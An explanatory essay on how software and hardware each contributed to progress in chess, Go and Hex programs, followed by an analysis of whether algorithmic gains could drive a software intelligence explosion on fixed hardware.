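Better software has raised the peak strength of both chess and Go programs. The clearest case is KataGo, a Go program that first matched a superhuman rival with about a fiftieth of the training compute and later became far stronger. In chess, new versions of Stockfish also beat old ones in long games, though by fewer rating points than in short games, largely because the best programs now draw so often.

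Board games make it possible to test the effects of software and hardware separately, which language models rarely allow. Anyone can run a 2013 chess program on a new computer, or slow a new program down to the speed of an old machine. Most of these experiments vary playing compute, the computation a program uses to choose its moves. Traditional chess programs need no training.

### Elo ratings

The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result of a match between them. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game is

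expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 means 76% and a lead of 400 means 91%. Expected scores depend only on rating differences, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any of them.

The formula assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by even more. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, points out that ratings would be uninformative for rock-paper-scissors. Go isn't perfectly transitive either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that beat KataGo after being trained to exploit its weaknesses.

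A program's rating also depends on its opponents. When Stockfish's developers tested its versions against each other, version 13 rated 631 points higher than version 3. On a list that includes many other programs, the gap was 379 points. Rating gains measured within one family of programs are therefore often too large.

### Old chess programs on new computers

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that hardware accounted for roughly half of the gain. The split is uncertain because new software and new computers often arrived together. In 2008, a Swedish rating list moved to faster machines just as a much stronger version of Rybka appeared, and the top rating jumped. Comparisons on equal hardware separate the two effects more clearly. On the same machine, the later Rybka 4.1 was rated 204 points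 above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) seem to give hardware much more credit in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They plotted the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 against computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. They attribute the other 12% to things like better algorithms.

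But this doesn't show that software contributed only 12%, because later programs had both better software and faster computers. Fitting a line to ratings and computing power therefore attributes much of software's contribution to hardware. On these figures, computing power grew 38% a year, which would account for 34 of the 38 points that programs gained annually. That would leave only 4 points a year for software, yet newer programs beat older ones by hundreds of points on identical machines.

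The astronomer Michael Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) separates the effect of better software from that of faster hardware by running the chess program Stockfish 8 at progressively slower simulated speeds. At the speed of a 1994 desktop computer, it still reached 2850, the rating of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. After redoing the calculation with measured processor speeds, Hippke changed the computer's date from 1994 to 1997, about nine years before the PC programs of the time reached that level. He estimates that better software was equivalent to at most two to three orders of magnitude more compute. The advantage shrank on the slowest machines, which are too slow for any program to play well.

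Hippke also tested an old program on new hardware, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The first old program he tried, Rebel 6.0 from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a recent Stockfish, so he couldn't measure the gap. He then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the new one. A good home processor had become about eight times as fast over those years, and eight times as much compute closed 189 rating points of the gap. That is 50% of the gap as measured on the list with many programs, and 30% as measured in Stockfish's own tests.

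Software improvements were equivalent to five doublings of compute, while hardware improvements provided three. Stockfish 3 caught up with Stockfish 13 once it had enough compute, but it needed four times as much as eight years of faster chips had provided. Stockfish 13 was therefore stronger than Stockfish 3 when both ran on a 2021 computer. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, but expected longer games to give a similar result.

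With unlimited time and memory, even an old chess program could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end of the game. In principle, old and new programs therefore have the same maximum strength, unlike training recipes whose losses level off at different values. Better software lets a chess program get closer to that maximum with the compute that exists.

### How much is a doubling of compute worth?

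The value of extra compute depends on how much a program already has. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke repeatedly halved Stockfish 8's compute and recorded how much its rating fell. The Stockfish project's wiki page, *Useful data*, reports similar tests.

| Evidence | Range of playing compute | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, 31 programs | 1957 to 2019 | 73 |
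| Hippke, Stockfish 8 | 4,300 to 8,500 positions a move | 335 |
| Hippke, Stockfish 8 | 68,000 to 137,000 positions a move | 175 |
| Hippke, Stockfish 8 | 8.7 to 17.5 million positions a move | 14 |
| *Useful data*, an older Stockfish | 60 to 480 seconds a game | 73 |
| *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 against version 17 | 10 to 40 seconds a game | 62 |
| *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 against version 17 | 60 to 240 seconds a game | 38 |

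The figure of 14 is probably too low. It comes from only 100 games, so luck could have shifted it by tens of points, and Stockfish's developers measured a much larger gain over a similar range. But every program tested over a wide range gained less from each further doubling.

The historical record of playing strength doesn't flatten in the same way, presumably because developers kept replacing the software. Each program's curve flattens, but the next program's curve is higher.

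### Neural evaluation in Stockfish

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then evaluates the positions it reaches. For years Stockfish evaluated them with a formula based on chess concepts that experts had written and tuned by hand. In August 2020 its developers added NNUE, a small neural network first used in programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that they trained the network on the program's evaluations of millions of positions after a moderately deep search. The network learns to estimate the result of such a search without running it.

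Most neural networks would be too slow to use in Stockfish. A chess move changes only a few squares, so NNUE updates the affected part of its calculation and reuses the rest. When the developers switched this shortcut off in a later version, Stockfish's speed fell by 46% and its rating by about 68 points.

Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that even with the shortcut, the new Stockfish examined only half as many positions per second as the old version. It was still 80 to 100 points stronger with the same thinking time because each evaluation was much better. The gap widened as the networks improved. By the time the developers deleted the handwritten formula in August 2023, it was about 250 points weaker, according to a project statement quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, a post on the chess site Lichess.

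The gain also appears at longer thinking times. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates each release at three of them:

| Stockfish version | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (January 2020) | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| 12 (September 2020), the first with NNUE | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| 14 (July 2021) | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 |
| 16 (June 2023) | 3515 | 3607 | 3621 |
| 18 (January 2026) | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

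Stockfish 12 gained 168 points in short games, 105 in long games and 90 in very long ones. From version 11 to version 18, the gains at those game lengths were 395, 244 and 225 points. Stockfish was already among the strongest programs in the world, so even the smallest gain raised peak strength.

### Testing a change in short and long games

Stockfish's developers test almost every proposed change, or patch, by having the new version play the old one. The games run on volunteers' computers through a system called Fishtest. In the first stage, each side has 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. A patch that passes enters a second stage with six times as much time.

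Each stage is a statistical test that keeps adding games until the results clearly favour one of two possibilities. Under one set of thresholds the project has used, the first stage decided between a loss of 0.5 Elo and a gain of 1.5, and the second between gains of 0.25 and 1.75. A patch would pass the first stage half the time if its true gain were 0.5 Elo, and the second stage half the time if its true gain were 1 Elo. Detecting such small differences takes tens of thousands of games, which is why the developers don't start with long games.

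The Stockfish project found that making the program 1% faster adds 2.10 points in the first stage of testing and 1.43 in the second, which uses longer games. The gain in the longer games is therefore about two-thirds as large. The proportion is similar for whole releases. Between versions 11 and 18, Stockfish's gain in long games was 62% of its gain in short games, and its gain in very long games was 57%.

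A program that runs 1% faster saves the same share of compute in a game of any length, but that saving raises its rating less in a longer game. The loss is different for an optimizer that helps only small language models, because the compute saving itself disappears in larger models.

Rating points can be misleading, as a comparison of Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14 shows. *Useful data* estimates that version 14 needs about six times as much time to match version 17 in short games and about 16 times as much in longer ones, so version 17's compute-equivalent gain more than doubled as the games got longer. The factor of 16 is an extrapolation, because in the longest test version 14 had eight times as much time and was still losing.

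Yet version 17's lead in rating points didn't grow. With equal time and unbalanced starting positions, it was 165 points ahead in short games and 164 in the longer ones. The multiplier grew because extra time helped version 14 less in the longer games, where four times as much time won back only 76 points, compared with 124 in short games. Someone who saw only the multiplier would have expected version 17's lead to grow.

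### Why rating gaps narrow near perfect play

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. As programs improve, they make fewer mistakes that an opponent can exploit, and more games end in draws. According to Stockfish's guide to its ratings, top programs draw nearly every game they start from a balanced position, especially with plenty of time and powerful hardware.

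Its example is a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better but scores only 58.5%, which is a lead of 60 Elo points. If only the 21 decisive games counted, the lead would be about 390 points. Draws also eventually limit ratings. If a program lost 5% of its games to a perfect player and drew the rest, the perfect player would be only 17 points ahead.

Testers avoid this problem by starting games from positions in which one side already has a clear advantage. Each program plays both sides, and the better one wins more often with the advantage or avoids losing more often without it. Version 17's lead over version 14 fell from 108 points in short games to 72 in the longer ones when the starting positions were more balanced, but it hardly changed when they were unbalanced. Draws therefore caused almost all of the one-third drop in this comparison.

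Chess endgames show how close programs are to perfect play. Researchers have calculated the best moves for every position with six or fewer pieces, and a program can look them up in tables during a game. Access to these tables added about 16 points to Stockfish 11 but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15, which evidently already played such positions almost perfectly.

### Go before AlphaGo

Go was much harder for computers than chess. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. It is also hard to write a formula that shows who is winning in Go, because a stone's value depends on distant parts of the board.

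The records that Grace collected show slow and uneven progress in computer Go before 2006, though popular accounts often describe a plateau. In a contest that ran until 2000, programs played strong teenagers with a handicap, which let the program place extra stones on the board before the game began. The smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but in another period it stayed the same for three years. Over three decades, programs gained about one stone a year.

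In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no formula for judging positions. The program plays many quick simulated games from the current position to the end, counts the wins, and spends more of its simulations on the moves that win more often. Go programs using it soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9×9 board. They also gained about 100 Elo points for each doubling of compute, though Grace notes that the gains shrank with further doublings.

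DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks that suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself. Thompson and colleagues put its rating at 5135, compared with 3800 for the best human.

Compute mattered in Go too. The same researchers roughly estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. But computing power explains only 49% of the variation among the Go programs they studied, compared with 88% in chess. The lower figure fits Go's history, which includes two large changes of method.

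Extra hardware probably couldn't have replaced those changes in practice. One commenter on Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) wrote that KataGo holds the rank of a strong amateur on a public Go server while running on a single processor core and barely looking ahead, and that older programs can't reach that rank even on large computing clusters. But KataGo relies on what its network learned during training, which took far more compute than its games do.

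### KataGo

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares David Wu's open-source program KataGo with Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a reimplementation of DeepMind's method that had won all 20 of its games against top professionals (reported in *ELF OpenGo*). Facebook trained ELF on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on at most 28 GPUs of the same type, using roughly 50 times less compute. In a 400-game match with equal search, KataGo won 239 games, a lead of 69 Elo points.

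Several of the improvements get more information out of the training games. A finished game gives the network only one result to learn from, so Wu made KataGo play most moves after a quick search to finish more games. It searches thoroughly on a random quarter of moves and learns which moves to choose only from those. KataGo also predicts the final owner of every point on the board, so if it loses because it misjudged one corner, it can learn which corner that was.

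Wu measured these changes by removing one at a time and training each resulting version for two days. Each change had cut the compute needed by a factor of between 1.25 and 1.65, and multiplying these factors gives 9.1. Three of the changes had little effect early in training and more later, so Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low for the full 19-day run. Wu also attributes some of the remaining difference from ELF to engineering. The reduction depends on the baseline too, and was about tenfold compared with Leela Zero, a volunteer project that also followed DeepMind's method.

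KataGo then went far beyond the level it had first matched cheaply. KataGo's project page gives the ratings of its successive networks on a single scale:

| Network | Days of self-play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 run, final network | 19 | 908 |
| 2020 run, early network of the same size | 15.5 | 959 |
| 2020 run, final network of the same size | 157 | 1645 |
| 2020 run, strongest larger network | 157 | 1919 |

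The 2019 network was slightly stronger than ELF. The page's rough guess for Leela Zero's best network is between 1250 and 1450 points, so the 2020 run surpassed both. That run used between 28 and 46 GPUs, for a total of about 6,700 GPU-days, while ELF took about 27,000. KataGo became around 1,000 points stronger than ELF and, if the chips were comparable, used about a quarter of the training compute.

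A better method matched an old result with less compute, and its developer then used part of the saved compute to go further. Strength kept rising, so the saving led to a higher peak. Forecasters assume this sequence when they treat a saving as extra compute at the frontier.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The ratings come mostly from games among KataGo's own networks, which can inflate differences. Every network also got the same amount of search, even though larger networks take longer to run. At the original network size, the gain was 737 points. Wu also improved the training method between the two runs, making training 1.5 to 2 times as efficient. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so we know only that KataGo surpassed the programs anyone could test.

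Since November 2020, volunteers have continued training KataGo on their own computers. By 2026 they had contributed more than 92 million games, and the project had moved to larger and redesigned networks. One design released in 2023 was about as strong as the largest earlier networks but faster to run. The strongest network on the project's training site dates from March 2026. A contributor trained it with a new optimizer, mostly on existing games, so a change in the training method again raised the peak. The site doesn't list how much compute this took.

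KataGo's methods may not help as much in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that finishing more long Go games may require a different use of compute than supplying more carefully searched chess positions.

### Hex

Hex is a simpler game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones used it to study how training compute affects strength, because the board size can vary and the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, the general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, and rated them against perfect play.

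On every board size, the best rating for a given amount of compute stayed at the level of random play until compute passed a threshold, then rose steadily by 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase until play was perfect. Between those two points, a player with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones.

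Training compute could also replace compute used during play. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a network search about 15 times less during a game and play equally well, until it no longer searched ahead. A developer with a more efficient training method can therefore choose between a stronger player and one that needs less compute to run.

Similar curves appear in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites research that found ratings rising with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

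Hex also shows that efficiency gains stop raising peak strength once a program plays perfectly. Jones's best network on the 9×9 board matched perfect play after less than three hours of training on one graphics card. Reaching that level in 20 minutes would save time, but the network couldn't get any better. On a board too large for anyone to play perfectly, the same efficiency gain would produce a stronger player.

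### How far the comparison with language models goes

The purpose of a chess or Go program is to win, and the rules determine who has won. Stockfish developers can therefore test a patch directly by checking whether the program wins more games with it. Language-model developers often measure pretraining loss instead and hope that task performance improves as loss falls.

Self-play also provides as much training data as a developer has the compute to generate, and the games get better as the program does. Text from the web is limited and doesn't improve with the model. KataGo's record is therefore a closer analogy for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers than for pretraining.

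Chess developers can also test changes near full scale. Fishtest's longer games take about a minute per player, and major competitions allow up to 90 minutes, which is less than a hundred times as long. Playing one more game at the longer setting takes almost no compute. A company can't retrain its largest language model to check each change, so more of the changes it adopts could fail at that scale.

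However, chess may understate how much software could still add in an open-ended field, because part of the shrinkage in chess ratings comes from draws. Most of what people want language models to do has no equivalent ceiling, although individual benchmarks do reach their maximum scores in much the same way. Chess may also be unusually regular. Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that people study chess because its progress has been long and steady, while other problems have gone from impossible to easy after a single discovery.

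Better software for these games also depended on better hardware. Christiano distinguishes programs that are simply better from programs that are better suited to bigger computers, and proposes two tests. One measures how many times less computing power the new program can use on an old computer and still beat the old program running at full speed. The other measures how many times more computing power the old program needs to beat the new program on a new computer. If the second factor is much larger, a good part of the progress came from adapting to bigger computers. Hippke's results suggest some adaptation, since Stockfish 8's advantage shrank on the slowest machines. The neural chess program Leela Chess Zero did even worse on slow processors, needing about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000.

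A new program run on a slow computer still benefits from the fast computers used to develop it. Stockfish's developers trained its network on millions of positions that a computer had already searched, and volunteers' machines tested the program's patches in enormous numbers of games. KataGo's networks took years of GPU time to train. Christiano wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules of thumb if producing them took more compute than the old program's developers could have used. Otherwise, he warned, the comparison could greatly overstate what human research achieved by itself.

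## Would software gains still extend the frontier if computing hardware stopped growing?

Software gains would probably still extend the frontier if computing hardware stopped growing, but more slowly than past rates of progress suggest. Some of Anthropic's record-setting models of 2026 used less than five times the training compute of GPT-4, so better training methods can move the frontier without much larger runs. But Anthropic's supply of compute for experiments was growing throughout, and nobody has seen what a leading company would achieve with a fixed supply.

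A developer with fixed hardware could still enlarge its biggest training run by taking chips away from experiments or customers. If the final run normally uses a tenth of the company's compute, this could enlarge it at most tenfold, and only once. After that, further progress would have to come from software. Forecasters disagree about whether that progress would fade or accelerate once AI systems did the research themselves.

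### The parameter r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built their March 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion around a parameter called r. Davidson gives the usual way to estimate it:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of inputs to AI research)

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. When r is above 1, doubling the total research done so far more than doubles efficiency, so the next doubling of research takes less time than the last. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer because ideas get harder to find, as some improvements, such as removing duplicated text from the training data, can be made only once.

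In the simplest version of the model, every doubling of efficiency multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes four months, later ones go as follows:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 58 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 1.4 months |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 5 days |

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli's paper for GovAI lists 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Eth and Davidson's own range was 1 to 4.

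Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that growth can become infinite in a finite time, as in the last row of the table, only if the time per round of improvement shrinks towards zero. A company that normally trains for three months with 10²⁶ FLOP could fit only about 6 × 10²⁴ into five days on the same chips. To keep shortening each round, it would have to train smaller models, which benefit less from innovations that work best at scale, or find improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch.

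### How growing training runs inflate r

The estimates of r use efficiency gains from years when training runs were growing quickly, and that growth kept raising the measured savings from scale-dependent innovations. With fixed hardware, those savings would stop rising. The estimates therefore use too high a numerator for predicting a software intelligence explosion, and the true r could be below 1.

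A single old invention can make a large difference to r. Tadepalli estimates from staff numbers that research inputs at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. In the MIT team's calculations, an unchanged family of models gained 63% a year on LSTMs. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of that gain by that of research inputs would add 0.57 to r without any new algorithm.

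Over a longer period, the first version of the MIT team's estimates gave a doubling time of 13 months instead of 7 when compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using the slower rate cuts r by almost half, regardless of how fast research inputs grow. If inputs grew 2.4-fold a year, r would fall from about 1.4 to 0.74. Neither value is a good estimate because the periods don't match, but the correction is large enough to change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

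The estimate is even lower if one counts only scale-invariant innovations. Tadepalli calculates from the same research that these improved efficiency 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. Dividing by the same growth in inputs gives an r of about 0.1, so doubling efficiency would take about ten doublings of research inputs.

Scale-dependent innovations would still help a developer with fixed hardware. If a developer limited to training runs of 10²² FLOP had invented the Transformer, it would have immediately received the full efficiency gain at that scale, which the MIT team estimates at several hundredfold. It would have missed only the additional gain from later, larger runs.

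The objection is also weaker if efficiency is improving faster than most studies suggest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold gains a year. With inputs growing 2.4-fold a year, that would put r at about 2.7. r would stay above 1 even after falling by almost half.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson accepts that scale-dependent innovations make an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably compare their recipes every few months, and training compute doesn't grow much in that time.

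In his invented example of recipes a year apart, holding compute at the earlier level cuts the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, so this lowers r by about a quarter. If the recipe improved steadily through the year and the company compared versions every three months, the same bias would inflate r by only about 7%.

A 7% correction matters more the closer r is to 1. It would hardly matter if r were 2, but Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07.

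The reply also depends on what companies do in private, and Davidson says he is guessing about that. The little that developers have published partly supports him. Microsoft AI and Reflection AI both test proposed changes at several model sizes, comparing them with their current recipe rather than a distant baseline. But the test models are smaller than the final one, so a company that relied on them alone would tend to understate gains that grow with scale. Neither company says how it would calculate a yearly rate of progress, and neither has led the frontier.

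More importantly, outside researchers calculated the published estimates of r from records that often cover a decade, such as those of the 231 language models that Ho and colleagues studied, not from companies' internal comparisons. Frequent testing inside a company doesn't correct those estimates. Davidson's argument therefore applies to the rumoured company figures of about tenfold a year, which outsiders can't check.

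Holding compute at its 2025 level may also understate what a company could do, because its 2026 recipe was designed for a 2026-sized run. Researchers who knew they would never get more than 2025's compute would have looked for methods that work best at that size, and might have found a better recipe for it.

### Do larger runs open up new ideas?

Compute can affect which innovations researchers find as well as how much each one helps. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes separate pools of innovations, each of which becomes useful only above some amount of training compute. As the largest training runs grow, researchers gain access to new pools, while more and more people search the old ones.

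On this view, past progress depended on growing compute in a way that frequent comparisons can't correct for. Researchers might have found the 2026 recipe only because they were working with 2026-sized runs. Larger runs also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. Even a terrible implementation might then beat the LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, which would still be obvious. At a small scale, a poor implementation could easily look worse than a well-tuned LSTM.

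The simplest conclusion is that progress at fixed compute would be slower than the historical record suggests. But Forethought argues that an explosion could also be more likely if each amount of compute has its own pool of useful methods, because the sizes of past pools are a poor guide to the size of the next one. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might draw on many methods that are useless at 10²⁷. Forethought offers only loose analogies for why larger amounts of compute might have richer pools: the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, and organising 10,000 people well probably brings greater gains than organising ten.

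The two conclusions apply to different situations. If hardware stopped growing today, no new pools would open, and researchers could use only those already within reach. The optimistic argument matters mainly for an explosion that starts after several more years of hardware growth. It also gives no reason to expect the next pool to be larger rather than smaller, so it mostly makes forecasts based on past rates less certain.

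However, better software might make some further innovations usable even on fixed hardware, if they need a capable model rather than a large number of operations. Reinforcement learning, for example, becomes useful once a base model can solve some of the problems, and a more efficient pretraining recipe can bring a model to that point with no extra compute. The MIT team's experiments can't show whether an innovation depends on the model's capability or on the amount of compute, because the larger runs also produced better models.

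### Tadepalli's two conditions

Most models of an explosion treat AI research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible because no number of first-year computer science students would match one of the field's best researchers. His model for GovAI separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do at all. Efficiency is how much research they produce on those tasks per unit of inference compute, the compute used to run finished models.

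The tasks complement one another, so fast progress on some can't fully make up for slow progress on the rest. If AI efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the tasks that only people can do hold everything up. With human staff of L and an automated share α, research output can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research can go at most about 6 times as fast as it would with people alone, however cheap AI becomes. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

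Progress in capability alone fails because the total supply of human and AI labour also limits research output. If a company's chips can run the equivalent of three times its human staff, research goes at most four times as fast, even if AI can do nearly every task. Automating more tasks only divides the same chips among more of them.

An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli calculates a separate version of r for each:

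| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The capability figure comes from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in task length to software and the rest to compute.

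Like the usual estimates of r, that 46% may be too high because researchers estimated it while training runs were growing. But with Tadepalli's other central values, software's share could fall to about 13% before the capability condition failed, whereas a 7% drop in the rate of efficiency progress would make the efficiency condition fail.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Among the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, 85% produced an explosion, compared with none of the fifth with the slowest.

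The central rate for efficiency progress averages four estimates that measure different things. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running open models, which Tadepalli puts at 3.2-fold a year after removing hardware improvements. The rest is split equally among Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining, an estimate for computer vision, and the 9% a year from scale-invariant innovations. Leaving out the 9% and dividing its weight between the other two training estimates would raise r for efficiency to about 1.24. Using only the 9% would lower it to 0.1. Averaging the four estimates partly corrects for scale dependence, but the size of the correction depends on the weights chosen.

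If Byrnes is right that distillation explains most of the estimated fall in running costs, costs will keep falling at this rate only while the best models keep improving. The efficiency condition could therefore fail if those models stopped improving, even though Tadepalli estimates the two rates separately.

In this model, a company that can run last year's AI researcher with a third of the compute can run three times as many, even if the saving doesn't improve its best model. Those extra researchers may find the innovations that extend the frontier. A saving at fixed performance that only helps followers catch up in the market could therefore still speed up research inside a leading laboratory.

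Tadepalli's model omits two relevant factors, superhuman research judgement and the compute that experiments use. It treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by such judgement.

### Can small experiments find frontier innovations?

A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. A company with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year for experiments could run 90 million tests at 10¹⁹ FLOP each, or 90 tests at 10²⁵ FLOP each. Hiring more researchers wouldn't increase either number, although they could choose and design the tests better.

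The evidence on how large the tests must be is mixed. The University of Chicago team, in its article for Epoch AI, thought the largest advances had needed a lot of compute. However, it classified methods partly by whether they appeared only in the largest models, which shows where developers used a method but not how much compute it took to find it. At the chip speed assumed earlier for gpt-oss-20b, one H100 could train the larger Transformer from the 2017 paper in about 16 hours. The chip time used for gpt-oss-20b would be enough to repeat that training about 13,000 times.

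Checking an idea can take far more compute than finding it. The optimizer SOAP, for instance, failed only when used in a large model. AI researchers who could run many small experiments could produce a long list of promising changes, but the company would still have to find out which ones work in a full-sized run.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, responds to this objection by arguing that the supply of experiments isn't fixed, because better algorithms let a company run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest runs count, and that these still need as much compute as before. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller tests. He also argues that the largest runs grew faster than the total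 supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, and progress should have slowed if those were the bottleneck.

This is a good argument against the claim that experiments must be some fixed fraction of the largest run. It is weaker against scale dependence, because experiments of every kind became larger in absolute terms even as near-frontier experiments became rarer. That growth may have revealed methods that smaller tests would have missed, and it would stop if computing hardware stopped growing.

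Economists describe the bottleneck with a formula for how well one input can replace another. With compute fixed and unlimited AI labour, the formula gives a maximum speed for research:

| Substitution parameter ρ | Maximum speed compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.1 | 1,000× |
| 0 | no maximum |

Estimates from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that an explosion would soon end. Davidson thinks −0.2 to 0 is more likely for AI research. Manufacturing studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to machines, while an explosion would involve changes of many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson finds it implausible that the maximum speed of AI research is less than ten times today's, because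 very capable researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise the software. He bases this judgement on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and no measurement of AI research supports it yet.

Davidson puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40% after allowing for these bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute in under a year without more hardware. He thinks a shortage of compute probably would not prevent the early stages but could well stop the later ones.

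*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the bottleneck, and it gives opposite answers depending on how research compute is counted. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute, they found that compute and labour were good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. When they measured compute by the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, the elasticity was about zero, which means that extra researchers can't replace missing experiments. The result therefore depends on a prior assumption about whether small experiments can substitute for frontier-sized ones.

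*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that falls between those extremes. It assumes that software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Ten times more AI labour on fixed hardware would then speed up progress only 3.5-fold. If algorithmic gains don't reduce the compute needed for experiments, an explosion would need an r of about 1.8 instead of 1. If they reduce it as fast as they reduce the compute needed for AI labour, the threshold returns to 1.

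METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that companies have a strong incentive to give their researchers more compute when they become more productive, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half. If he is right, Anthropic's recent pace is a poor guide to what AI researchers would achieve with a fixed number of chips.

Some forecasts of a compute slowdown treat experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. In such a model, adding AI researchers can't make up for missing experiments, so a software intelligence explosion is ruled out by assumption. The model can still estimate how much a slowdown would delay progress if no explosion happens, but its results aren't evidence that an explosion is impossible.

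### Limits on the size of training runs

Some proposals for slowing AI would cap the compute used in any one training run. A cap works only as long as better training methods don't make up for the missing compute. Forethought cites a proposed international agreement with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year, so they also wanted to ban research on better algorithms, which they admitted would be controversial.

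The table compares three rates of progress under such a cap. Effective compute is measured relative to the recipe in use when the cap begins.

| Efficiency progress under the cap | Effective compute of a 10²⁴ run after five years | Time to match today's recipe at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4 years |
| Doubling every 13 months | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |
| Scale-invariant innovations only, about 9% a year | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 53 years |

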